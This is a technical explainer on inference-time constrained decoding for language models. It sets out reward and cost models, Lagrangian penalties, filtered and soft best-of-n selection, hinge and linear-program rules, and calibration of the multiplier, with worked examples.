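# Constrained Decoding at Inference Time with Separate Reward and Cost Models

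## Background: reward, cost and a constraint applied without retraining

Constrained decoding at inference time is a family of methods for getting helpful answers from a language model while holding their harmfulness below a set level, without changing the model's weights. A language model writes a response one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution. Ordinarily the user gets whatever the draw produces. Under constrained decoding, a program called the decoder first has the model produce several candidates, either whole responses or pieces of them. Two further learned models score each candidate, one for helpfulness and one for harm, and the decoder looks for the highest helpfulness score that the limit on harm allows. (Engineers also use the phrase "constrained decoding" for forcing output into a fixed format such as valid JSON,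 which is a different technique.)

The reward and cost models both come from research on training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgements of responses, fit a reward model to those judgements, and then fine-tune the language model until its responses score well. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024; preprint 2023) splits the judgement into a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harm, and sets a limit on the cost. Decoding methods keep the two models and the limit but omit the fine-tuning.

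### Learning the two scores

Annotators mostly compare responses instead of grading them. Given a prompt $x$ and two responses, they mark the one they prefer. The Bradley-Terry model, the usual statistical account of such choices, gives each response a hidden score and makes the probability of winning depend on the gap between the scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

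When two responses have equal scores, each is equally likely to be preferred, while a gap of 2 gives the higher-scored response an 88% chance. To fit the reward model $r$, developers minimise $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over a large set of pairs, where $y_w$ is the response the annotator preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. The reward model is usually a converted language model. Dai and colleagues replaced the final layer of LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, with one that outputs a single number.

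This formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. Because annotators compare responses to the same prompt, the constant could even differ from one prompt to the next without changing the loss. A reward of 3 therefore means nothing on its own. A decoder can still use these scores to rank candidates for a single prompt, but they can't be used to set a limit on harm, which needs a fixed point on the scale.

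The cost model $c$ gets its fixed point from a second kind of annotation. In the Safe RLHF data, crowdworkers first labelled each question and answer as safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant no risk in any of 14 categories, including violence, privacy violation, self-harm and financial crime. They then ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The two rankings can conflict. For a prompt asking how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher on helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher on harmlessness. Annotators also agreed with each other more often on the separate questions (69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety) than when Dai and colleagues asked for a single overall preference (61.7%).

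Write $s = +1$ for a response labelled harmful and $s = -1$ for one labelled harmless, and let $y_w$ now be the *more harmful* of the pair. The cost loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_c = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(c(x,y_w) - c(x,y_l))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(s_w\, c(x,y_w)) + \log\sigma(s_l\, c(x,y_l))\big]$$

The first term is again the Bradley-Terry loss, which orders responses by harm. The second pushes the cost of every harmful response above zero and that of every harmless one below it. Dai and colleagues interpret this second term as further comparisons, each against an imaginary response $y_0$ with cost zero, exactly on the border between safe and unsafe. Under this interpretation, $\sigma(c)$ is the predicted probability that a response is worse than borderline, so a cost of $-3$ corresponds to about 5%. The interpretation is only rough because the same cost also has to fit the rankings.

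Both terms in the loss are useful. When Dai and colleagues trained a cost model on rankings alone, it predicted the safety labels with 55.4% accuracy, little better than chance, and its costs for safe and unsafe responses overlapped too much for any threshold to be usable. With the labels in the loss, the first-round cost model classified 95.6% of test responses correctly. Using the raw output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, without rankings, reduced harm much less efficiently in training. Even with both terms, a cost model fitted to data from all three rounds of the project got only 85.8% of safety labels right. A *feasible* response, meaning one that passes the learned cost test, may therefore still be unsafe.

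### The constrained objective

A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the language model as it stands before anyone optimises it against the two scores. The problem that both training and decoding try to solve is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}[c(x,y)] \le \tau$$

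Here $\tau$ is the cost threshold, the highest average cost allowed. The KL divergence measures how much one distribution over responses differs from another. For one prompt, it is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses drawn from $\pi$, and the objective averages this over prompts. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as $\pi$ puts more probability on responses that are unlikely under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For example, if $\pi$ removes responses that hold half of the probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and doubles the probability of the rest, the divergence is $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

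The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much the reward must increase to justify a given amount of movement away from the reference model. Without it, optimisation would drift towards odd responses that happen to score well. Researchers call this overoptimisation, meaning that the learned score keeps rising while true quality falls.

A constraint is awkward to optimise directly, so the standard move is to turn it into a price. Introduce a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ and score responses by $r - \lambda c$, so that one unit of cost cancels $\lambda$ units of reward. For any fixed $\lambda$ the best policy then has an exact form, which Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, derive for training and Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, derive for decoding:

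$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big((r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y))/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

The denominator $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The rest of the formula multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows with the response's net score.

Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the reference model gives two responses equal probability. The first has reward 2 and cost 3, and the second has reward 1 and cost $-3$. With $\lambda = 0$, the first response gets 73% of the probability and the average cost is about 1.4. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the net scores become 0.5 and 2.5, the first response's probability falls to 12%, and the average cost drops to about $-2.3$. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the average cost under $\pi_\lambda$ never rises as $\lambda$ grows. The right multiplier is therefore the smallest that brings the average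 cost down to $\tau$, or zero if the reward-only policy already meets the limit.

Safe RLHF searches for this policy by changing the model's weights. At each step, the model in training writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward and cost models score them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (proximal policy optimization) shifts the weights towards responses with high $r - \lambda c$. A KL penalty on each token, with $\beta = 0.1$, limits this shift; Dai and colleagues include it in the training procedure but not in their stated objective. The training program also keeps a running average $\bar{c}$ of recent costs and updates $\ln\lambda \leftarrow \ln\lambda + \alpha\lambda(\bar{c} - \tau)$, where $\alpha$ is a step size. As a result, $\lambda$ and the weight on avoiding harm relative to helpfulness rise while the average cost exceeds the limit and fall once it drops below. Dai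 and colleagues ran three rounds, with $\tau$ set to 0 in the first and $-3$ in the other two. Annotators flagged 2.45% of the final model's responses as harmful, compared with 53.08% for the starting model.

Later training methods keep the scheme and change the machinery. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same rule for $\lambda$ to models that take images as well as text. Liu and colleagues drop reinforcement learning in favour of direct preference optimization, which fits the policy to comparisons directly. (Readers who go to the papers should watch the signs. Dai and colleagues write the limit as average cost plus $d$ at most zero, so their $d$ is $-\tau$, while *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses $d$ for the threshold itself.)

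### What changes when the weights stay frozen

The formula for $\pi_\lambda$ uses only $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, $r$ and $c$, which all exist before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is one way to approximate $\pi_\lambda$. Another is to draw candidates from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and use the scores to decide which to keep. Chittepu and colleagues take the second approach in a method called LARA. They choose $\lambda$ once, on a small set of prompts, and then use $r - \lambda c$ as the score in an existing decoder.

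The most practical difference is that changing a decoder's threshold $\tau$ doesn't require retraining. For a trained constrained policy, training fixes $\tau$ in the weights, so a developer who wants a stricter version for a children's tutoring service has to train again. With a decoder, one copy of the model can serve two deployments with different limits, although a decoder that uses a penalty needs a new $\lambda$ for each new $\tau$.

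Applying the constraint at inference time has two drawbacks. First, the reward and cost models have to run on every request, whereas a trained policy no longer needs them once training ends. Second, the decoder can select only from responses that the reference policy generates. If one response in a thousand from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is both safe and useful for some prompt, a decoder that draws 16 candidates has about a 1.6% chance of seeing one, whereas training can make such responses common. If no candidate is feasible, the decoder must either return one that exceeds the cost limit or abstain, by giving a refusal or returning nothing.

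### Three meanings of a limit on cost

"Cost at most $\tau$" can mean three different things, each stricter than the one before:

- The average over all prompts and responses stays within the limit: $\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}[c(x,y)] \le \tau$. This is the expected-cost constraint in the objective above.
- The average stays within the limit for each prompt separately: $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[c(x,y)] \le \tau$ for every $x$.
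- Every single response stays within the limit: $c(x,y) \le \tau$ with probability one, for every $x$. This is an almost-sure constraint.

Suppose $\tau = 0$ and a model gives ten responses, one to each of ten different prompts. Nine have cost $-2$, and the tenth, a set of working instructions for something dangerous, has cost $+12$. The average is $(-18 + 12)/10 = -0.6$, so the expected-cost constraint holds. The almost-sure constraint fails on the tenth response. If the model always answers the tenth prompt the same way, the per-prompt constraint fails too, since the average cost for that prompt is 12. Now suppose all ten responses are draws for the same prompt. The per-prompt average is then $-0.6$, so the per-prompt constraint holds, but one user in ten still gets the instructions.

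This is possible because harmless responses offset harmful ones in an average. The nine mild answers in the example fall a total of 18 below the limit, and the dangerous one exceeds it by only 12. Whether a policy meets the limit therefore depends on the mix of prompts. A policy that meets it when most requests are for recipes and homework help may break it when more of them are about weapons, even though it answers each question the same way. Chittepu and colleagues warn about a version of this problem, in which the prompts used to set $\lambda$ differ from those that arrive in deployment.

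Real measurements resemble the toy example. Liu and colleagues sampled five responses to each of 2,000 test prompts, and the model they judged best had an average cost of $-0.58$ against a limit of 0, with a reported spread of ±16.70. If costs followed a bell curve with that spread, a little under half of the responses would exceed the limit that the model satisfies on average. Lowering the threshold leaves some margin, but the average alone still guarantees little. If costs cannot go below $-20$ and the average is $-3$, Markov's inequality allows up to 85% of responses to have a cost of zero or more. Policies in practice do far better than this worst case, but the constraint does not require them to.

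Dai and colleagues first require a cost of at most zero for every response to every prompt. They then limit the average cost instead, because reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to enforce the stricter requirement. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, make the same change for the same reason, since the strict limit covers every possible response and a neural network is hard to train to that standard. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that Safe RLHF offers no formal assurance about how likely the trained model is to satisfy even the relaxed limit.

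Fine-tuning has to shape a distribution over all possible responses, and a model that samples from its full vocabulary gives nearly every string of tokens some probability, however small. A decoder can instead check a specific response before the user sees it. It computes $c(x,y)$, compares the result with $\tau$, and withholds the response if it fails. This rule meets the third constraint by construction, provided the decoder abstains when nothing passes, which is why some decoding methods can claim almost-sure safety where trained policies cannot. The claim applies only to safety as measured by the learned cost, which can be wrong. Decoders that only subtract a penalty don't have this guarantee. Chittepu and colleagues present LARA as meeting a limit on expected cost, the same soft constraint that Safe RLHF uses.

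### Where the scores can enter

A decoder can apply the scores at three points, and the simplest is after the model has finished. The decoder draws $n$ complete responses, scores each one, and returns the best under a rule that combines $r$ and $c$. This matches how the scoring models were trained, since they learned from annotators' comparisons of complete responses. It also matches the theory, since $\pi_\lambda$ is a distribution over complete responses. Chittepu and colleagues claim an exact link between their $\lambda$ and the limit on average cost only for methods that work on complete responses.

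The decoder can also apply the scores before the model chooses each token, raising the probability of continuations that look helpful and lowering that of continuations that look harmful. This can prevent harm early and avoids using compute to finish responses that the decoder would discard. Because the response is still unfinished, the exact next-token probabilities under $\pi_\lambda$ would require a sum over every possible completion, which is infeasible. Token-level methods therefore use approximations, and Chittepu and colleagues call their own token-level version a heuristic for this reason. A common approximation is a prefix value model, which predicts the reward or cost of the finished response from the unfinished one.

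Search over blocks lies between these two, where a block is a run of tokens such as a sentence or a reasoning step. The model generates several candidates for the next block, and the decoder scores the resulting partial responses, drops the weak ones and extends the rest. Lambert describes this kind of pruning for reward models that score intermediate steps. With separate reward and cost scores, the decoder can also track the cost so far, and $\tau$ then becomes a budget from which each new block's cost is subtracted.

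## Choosing among complete responses: filters, penalties and how to set the penalty

The reference policy generates several complete responses to a prompt, and the decoder chooses among them using each one's reward and cost. It can discard every response whose cost exceeds the threshold $\tau$ and rank the rest by reward, or it can subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward and rank them all by the result. Filtering needs only $\tau$, but subtracting also needs a multiplier $\lambda$, and a good value takes some work to find.

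### Constrained best-of-n

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, define the filtering rule as follows, for a prompt $x$:

1. Draw $n$ complete responses $y_1, \dots, y_n$ independently from $\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)$.
2. Compute $c(x, y_i)$ for each, and keep those with $c(x, y_i) \le \tau$.
3. If any remain, return the one with the highest reward $r(x, y_i)$.
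4. If none remain, abstain.

(They write the test as a safety score that must reach a minimum, which is the same test with the sign reversed.) Suppose five draws give these candidates, with $\tau = 0$:

| Candidate | Reward $r$ | Cost $c$ | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1 | yes |
| B | 3.5 | 0.8 | no |
| C | 3 | −0.2 | yes |
| D | 1 | −2 | yes |
| E | 4 | 2.5 | no |

The filter removes B and E, and the decoder returns C, which has the highest reward of the remaining three. Step 4 makes the rule satisfy the almost-sure constraint on the learned cost. If the decoder instead returned the least harmful failing candidate, it would exceed the limit on the prompts where the reference policy produces no acceptable candidate.

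How often the decoder abstains depends on $q$, the probability that a single draw is feasible. At least one of $n$ draws is feasible with probability

$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

With $q = 0.2$ and $n = 10$, this is 0.89, so the decoder abstains about one time in nine. Reaching 95% takes 14 draws, or 299 if $q$ is 0.01.

The formula applies to one prompt at a time, and using an average $q$ over many prompts overestimates the chance of getting a feasible response. If half of the prompts have $q = 0.39$ and the other half have $q = 0.01$, the average is still 0.2, but ten draws produce a feasible response only 54% of the time, because the easy prompts rarely need the extra draws and the hard ones need many more. Filtering also reduces the number of candidates the decoder can choose from. With $q = 0.2$, about two of ten draws survive, so the decoder picks the one with the higher reward from about two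 responses. To choose among ten, it would have to draw about fifty.

An overcautious cost model makes this worse by lowering $q$. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* compares two cost models on the same 1,000 labelled responses, of which 466 were safe. The Safe RLHF cost model passed only 44 of the safe responses and none of the unsafe ones. A classifier trained on safety labels without rankings passed 444 safe responses and 8 unsafe ones. If the candidates for some prompt had this mix, $q$ would be 0.044 with the first cost model and 0.452 with the second. In ten draws, the decoder would find at least one response it could return 36% of the time with the first and 99.8% of the time with the second.

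The proposed explanation is that $k$ responses to a prompt yield $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ labels. As $k$ grows, the ranking term in the cost loss can outweigh the labels and give a safe response a cost above zero only because it is slightly worse than other safe responses. In a toy calculation, this happens with about five responses. The exact numbers deserve little weight, though, because they imply 57.8% accuracy for the Safe RLHF cost model, far below the 85.8% that Dai and colleagues reported for theirs, and come from a paper that proposes a competing method.

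Ranking the survivors by reward can also favour an unsafe response that the filter let through, a problem that a later section takes up.

### Distance from the reference policy, and soft best-of-n

The constrained objective charges $\beta$ for each unit of KL divergence from the reference policy. Best-of-n has no $\beta$, and the number of samples takes its place. To see how, rank all possible responses by score, and let $u$ be the share of the reference policy's probability that lies on responses scoring no higher than a given one. For a single draw, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ draws, its density is $n u^{n-1}$, which concentrates near 1 as $n$ grows. The divergence between the two is

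$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This calculation assumes that no two responses tie and that no single response has much probability. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) notes that earlier papers treated the formula as the exact divergence until later proofs showed that it is an upper bound. The bound is 1.40 at $n = 10$, 2.05 at $n = 20$ and 5.91 at $n = 1000$, so going from 10 to 1000 samples adds only about 4.5. The bound holds for any score the decoder maximises, including $r - \lambda c$.

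The best-of-n bound on KL divergence from the reference policy, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, does not hold for constrained best-of-n with abstention when only answered prompts are counted. If a response from the reference policy is feasible with probability $q$, a policy that returns only feasible responses has a divergence of at least $\log(1/q)$, even before ranking by reward. For $q = 0.2$ that is 1.61, already more than the 1.40 allowed for plain best-of-10. A large divergence isn't a fault in itself here, because the filter is meant to move the policy away from harmful responses. But using the best-of-n bound to judge how far a filtered decoder has moved will underestimate the divergence.

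Soft best-of-n brings $\beta$ back. The decoder draws $n$ responses as before, gives each a score $s_i$, and then picks one at random with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(s_i/\beta)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(s_j/\beta)}.$$

Applied to the feasible candidates A, C and D with $s = r$ and $\beta = 1$, this returns C 67% of the time, A 24% and D 9%. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the rule becomes ordinary best-of-n. As $\beta$ grows, the choice becomes uniform, which amounts to a single draw from the reference policy. (The symbols vary between papers. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* writes $\lambda$ for this temperature, while Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, write $\beta$ for its inverse.)

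The main attraction of the soft rule is that it approximates the exponentially tilted policy from the previous section, in which each response's reference probability is multiplied by $\exp(s/\beta)$. When scores lie between 0 and 1, the divergence of the soft rule from that policy is at most

$$\frac{1}{n}\sinh^2\!\Big(\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big).$$

With $\beta = 1$ and $n = 10$, this formula guarantees a divergence of at most 0.027, which is very small. With $\beta = 0.1$, guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.01 takes about 550,000 samples. A small $\beta$ puts nearly all the probability on the best responses, but the decoder cannot return a response it never drew. The $1/n$ rate cannot be improved in general.

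Randomising also spreads the choice over several candidates, so one overestimated score matters less. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this with 75 candidates per decision in models that control robots and found only a modest benefit. No single temperature did best on both safety and task performance under every type of scoring error.

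### Subtracting a penalty

A decoder that ranks by $r - \lambda c$ skips the filter altogether. For the same five candidates, the scores at four values of $\lambda$ are:

| Candidate | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.3$ | $\lambda = 0.6$ | $\lambda = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (2, −1) | 2 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 4 |
| B (3.5, 0.8) | 3.5 | **3.26** | 3.02 | 1.9 |
| C (3, −0.2) | 3 | 3.06 | **3.12** | 3.4 |
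| D (1, −2) | 1 | 1.6 | 2.2 | **5** |
| E (4, 2.5) | **4** | 3.25 | 2.5 | −1 |

With no penalty, the decoder returns E, the most harmful candidate. At a penalty of 0.3 it returns B, which is still over the limit even though three feasible candidates were available. At 0.6 it returns the same candidate as the filter. At 2 it returns D, the least helpful of the five, because D's cost of −2 adds four points to its score. The penalty term keeps raising a response's score as its cost falls, even after the response has met the limit.

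The penalised score selects the same response as the filter for any $\lambda$ between 0.5 and about 1.11. Below that range it selects a response that is too harmful, and above it one that is needlessly unhelpful. The range differs between prompts, so a single $\lambda$ for all of them has to be a compromise.

Sometimes no $\lambda$ reproduces the filter's choice. Suppose a stricter deployment sets $\tau = -0.5$. Only A and D now pass, and the filter returns A, but the penalised score never does. C scores higher than A when $\lambda < 1.25$, and D scores higher than A when $\lambda > 1$. A lies below the straight line joining C and D on a plot of reward against cost, and a linear score can only select candidates on the outer edge of the plotted points.

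In return, the penalty is somewhat sensitive to the size of the violation. The filter rejects a response with a cost of 0.01 and accepts one with a cost of −0.01, though no cost model is that precise, and then ignores cost when choosing among the accepted responses. The penalised decoder also always returns a response, which is convenient for users but bad for safety when every candidate is harmful.

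### The hinge penalty

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* proposes a score that charges only for the part of the cost above the threshold:

$$u(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda \max\big(c(x,y) - \tau,\ 0\big).$$

Under the hinge rule, feasible responses keep their full reward and gain nothing from being safer than necessary. In the example, the decoder returns E at $\lambda = 0$, B at 0.3 and 0.6, and C at every value above 0.625, so increasing $\lambda$ further never makes it return D. A very large $\lambda$ gives the same result as the filter whenever a feasible candidate exists. When none exists, the hinge rule still returns a candidate, whose violation is close to the smallest available, so a developer who wants the decoder to abstain has to add that separately.

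In training, the same paper applies the hinge to the average cost, $\max(\mathbb{E}[c] - \tau, 0)$, but at decoding time it applies the hinge to each response. The per-response version is stricter, since the average of the hinges is never smaller than the hinge of the average. For the ten responses from the previous section, nine with cost −2 and one with cost 12, the average cost is −0.6, so with $\tau = 0$ the hinge on the average is zero. The average of the per-response hinges is 1.2.

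If at least one candidate satisfies $c \le \tau$ and rewards are at most $R_{\max}$, then setting $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$ guarantees that the decoding rule chooses a response with a cost of at most $\tau + \epsilon$. A response that exceeds the limit by more than $\epsilon$ scores below $R_{\max} - \lambda\epsilon \le 0$, so it can't outscore the safe candidate, which scores at least zero.

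The last step assumes that the safe candidate's reward is not negative, which the stated condition, $|r| \le R_{\max}$, doesn't ensure. If $R_{\max} = 4$ and $\epsilon = 0.4$, then $\lambda = 10$. A safe response with reward −3 scores −3. A harmful one with reward 4 that exceeds the limit by 0.5 scores $4 - 5 = -1$, so it is chosen even though its violation is larger than $\epsilon$. Replacing $R_{\max}$ with the full range of the rewards, here 8, fixes this and doubles $\lambda$. The range is also the more sensible quantity because learned rewards have no natural zero.

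The experimental evidence for the rule is limited. For each of 80 prompts, the researchers drew ten responses from a model trained by their own method and ten from a Safe RLHF model, used the hinge score to select one from each set, and had a human expert judge the selected responses. The expert rated 76 of the first model's responses safe and 73 both safe and helpful, compared with 49 and 44 for Safe RLHF. Because the researchers used the same selection rule for both models, the difference reflects how the models were trained. They didn't test a filter, a linear penalty or a single draw, so the results don't show how much the hinge contributed.

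### Limiting the average over a random choice

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Safety Game*, a paper published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, let the decoder choose at random and limit the average cost of that choice. Each prompt comes with a finite set of candidates plus a fallback $y_s$, usually a refusal. Let $p_i$ be the probability of returning candidate $i$. The decoder measures reward and cost relative to the fallback and solves

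$$\max_{p}\ \sum_i p_i\,\big(r_i - r_s\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i p_i\,\big(c_i - c_s\big) \le T,$$

where the $p_i$ are non-negative and sum to one, and $T$ is the extra risk allowed over the fallback. This is a linear program, which standard software solves almost instantly for a handful of candidates. The decoder then draws one response according to $p$. If the solver fails or finds no feasible solution, it returns the fallback.

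For the five candidates, let the fallback have reward 0 and cost −3, and set $T = 3$, which is the same as limiting the average cost to zero. The solution is to return C with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. The average cost is $0.8 \times (-0.2) + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0$ and the average reward is 3.1, slightly more than the filter's 3. The gain comes from giving one user in five response B, which exceeds the limit and which the filter would have blocked. The per-prompt constraint of the previous section allows this because it limits only the average cost.

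The linear program mixes only B and C, which tie under the penalized score $r - \lambda c$ at $\lambda = 0.5$. With a single limit on cost, two candidates are always enough for an optimal solution.

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh derive the program from a game in which the model doesn't know whether the user is benign or malicious. The model commits to a mixture of responses, and a chance event then decides whether the payoff rewards helpfulness or penalises risk above the budget. In its general form the penalty has a maximum weight $M$, and the game's value works out to

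$$\max_p\ \sum_i p_i(r_i - r_s) - M \max\Big(\sum_i p_i(c_i - c_s) - T,\ 0\Big).$$

This is again a hinge penalty, applied to the mixture's average cost. For large enough $M$, it gives the same answer as the hard limit.

The method needs no access to the model's weights, and its basic form doesn't need separate reward and cost models either. The decoder asks the language model whether each candidate answers the question well and whether it is potentially harmful, and uses the normalised log-probability of "yes" as the score. Any external scorer can replace these probes. With the probes, the limit applies to the average logarithm of the probability of harm, which can give a very different result from averaging the probability itself. Suppose the model gives the fallback a 1% probability of being harmful. An even mixture of a candidate at 0.01% and one at 100% has the same average log-probability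 as the fallback, yet half of the responses are certain to be harmful by the model's own estimate. This example is extreme, since few candidates are much safer than a refusal.

Tightening the budget also protects against errors in the risk scores. If every score is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, solving the program with budget $T - 2\varepsilon$ keeps the true average risk within $T$. The factor of two arises because the candidate's score and the fallback's score can both be wrong. The error must be within $\varepsilon$ for every candidate in the set, so a small average error is not enough.

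Nguyen and Tran-Thanh compared selection rules on SORRY-Bench, which has 440 unsafe instructions, each with 16 ready-made, human-labeled responses. Every rule used scores from the same safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, so that only the rule differed. The best of the threshold filters, whose cutoffs ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, selected a safe response for 338 instructions, and the linear program did so for 419. Most of the difference came from responses that people judged safe but the classifier was unsure about.

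This result is a little surprising because the program has a looser constraint than the filter. At an equal limit, it can return anything the filter can, plus mixtures that contain riskier candidates. The additional safe answers presumably come from how the tuned budget interacts with the helpfulness scores on this benchmark. Every instruction in the benchmark is unsafe and the labels count refusals as safe, so the 419 measures successful refusal more than a balance between safety and helpfulness. On ordinary requests, where all candidates carry low risk, the program, the filter and plain best-of-n behaved almost identically.

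The advantage disappears when the scores are poor. With self-probing, the selected responses fulfilled 5% of SORRY-Bench requests for LLaMA-2-7B, compared with 27% for the best competing ranking rule. For the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B, they fulfilled 42%, which was worse than every competing rule. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh attribute this to badly calibrated probes and report that a stronger external scorer fixed it.

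### Deriving the multiplier

The penalised score needs a $\lambda$, and trial and error is a poor way to find one. LARA, the method of Chittepu and colleagues, computes it from the limit on average cost. The derivation starts by moving the constraint into the objective:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda\tau.$$

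For any policy that meets the limit, the term $\lambda(\tau - \mathbb{E}[c])$ is nonnegative, so $\mathcal{L}$ is at least as large as the original objective. The dual function $g(\lambda) = \max_\pi \mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)$ is therefore an upper bound on what any allowed policy can achieve. The lowest such bound equals the true optimum if some policy has an average cost strictly below $\tau$ (Slater's condition). One can then look for the single number $\lambda$ that minimizes $g$ instead of searching over policies.

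The maximum over policies has a closed form. For one prompt, let $Z_\lambda(x)$ be the average of $\exp((r - \lambda c)/\beta)$ over draws from the reference policy. Substituting the formula for the tilted policy $\pi_\lambda$ shows that, for any $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r - \lambda c] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z_\lambda(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda).$$

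The last term is never positive and vanishes only when $\pi = \pi_\lambda$. The tilted policy is thus the best one for that $\lambda$, and

$$g(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\log Z_\lambda(x)\big] + \lambda\tau.$$

Differentiating twice gives

$$g'(\lambda) = \tau - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[c], \qquad g''(\lambda) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\lambda}(c)\big] \ge 0.$$

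The slope of $g$ is the limit minus the average cost. Because this slope never decreases as $\lambda$ grows, the average cost never increases. In the tilted policy, a slightly larger $\lambda$ multiplies each response's probability by a factor that shrinks as its cost grows, which moves probability from responses with above-average cost to those with below-average cost. The average cost falls at a rate equal to the variance of the cost divided by $\beta$, so it falls fast when the responses to a prompt differ a lot in harmfulness and stays the same when they are equally harmful.

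This means $\lambda$ can be found by bisection. If the average cost already meets the limit $\tau$ at $\lambda = 0$, the answer is 0. Otherwise the program tests the midpoint of an interval from 0 to some maximum $\Lambda$. If the average cost there exceeds $\tau$, the answer lies in the upper half, and if not, in the lower half. The program then repeats the test on that half. Twenty steps shrink the interval by a factor of about a million.

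Testing a value of $\lambda$ needs no new text. The program draws $K$ responses to each of $N$ calibration prompts once, scores them, and reuses them with different weights. For one prompt the estimated cost is

$$\hat{c}_\lambda(x) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^K w_k\, c(x,y_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^K w_k}, \qquad w_k = \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y_k) - \lambda c(x,y_k)}{\beta}\Big).$$

Chittepu and colleagues used 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. To allow for differences between calibration and deployment, they repeated the search on 10,000 random resamples of the calibration data, which took about two minutes, and kept the 97.5th percentile of the resulting multipliers. Taking a high percentile errs towards safety, and they describe the method as an unproven heuristic.

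### How accurate the estimate is

A theorem bounds the error of the estimate without the percentile adjustment. It assumes that rewards and costs have limits, $|r| \le R$ and $|c| \le C$, that the calibration prompts are independent draws from the same distribution as those in deployment, that the true multiplier $\lambda^*$ lies strictly between 0 and $\Lambda$, and that $g''$ stays above some positive $\mu$ on the whole interval. Then, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

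$$|\hat\lambda - \lambda^*| \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}, \qquad \varepsilon = C\sqrt{\frac{8}{N}\log\frac{2N+2}{\delta}} + \frac{\Lambda C^2}{N\beta} + \frac{C}{\sqrt{K}}\Big(e^{2A} + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{4A}\Big),$$

where $A = (R + \Lambda C)/\beta$. The result also requires $\varepsilon$ to be smaller than $\mu$ times the distance from $\lambda^*$ to the nearer end of the interval.

The three terms come from having finitely many prompts, from a grid used in the proof, and from having finitely many responses per prompt. The exponentials in the third term make it very large, even for mild values such as $R = 2$, $C = \Lambda = \beta = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. With 2,000 prompts and 20 responses per prompt, the first term is about 0.21, the second is negligible, and the third is about 18,000. Reducing the third to 0.1 would take roughly 670 billion responses per prompt. The theorem establishes that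 the estimate converges as both $N$ and $K$ grow, but its bound is too loose to be useful at practical sizes, so whether 20 responses are enough has to be tested by experiment.

### Does the multiplier sit at the boundary?

Chittepu and colleagues tested this with best-of-20 on prompts from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. They fine-tuned two small language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, on general instructions and measured the average reward and cost of the selected responses at different values of $\lambda$. They report that values below the calibrated one violated the limit, and values above it met the limit but reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. A larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, showed the same pattern.

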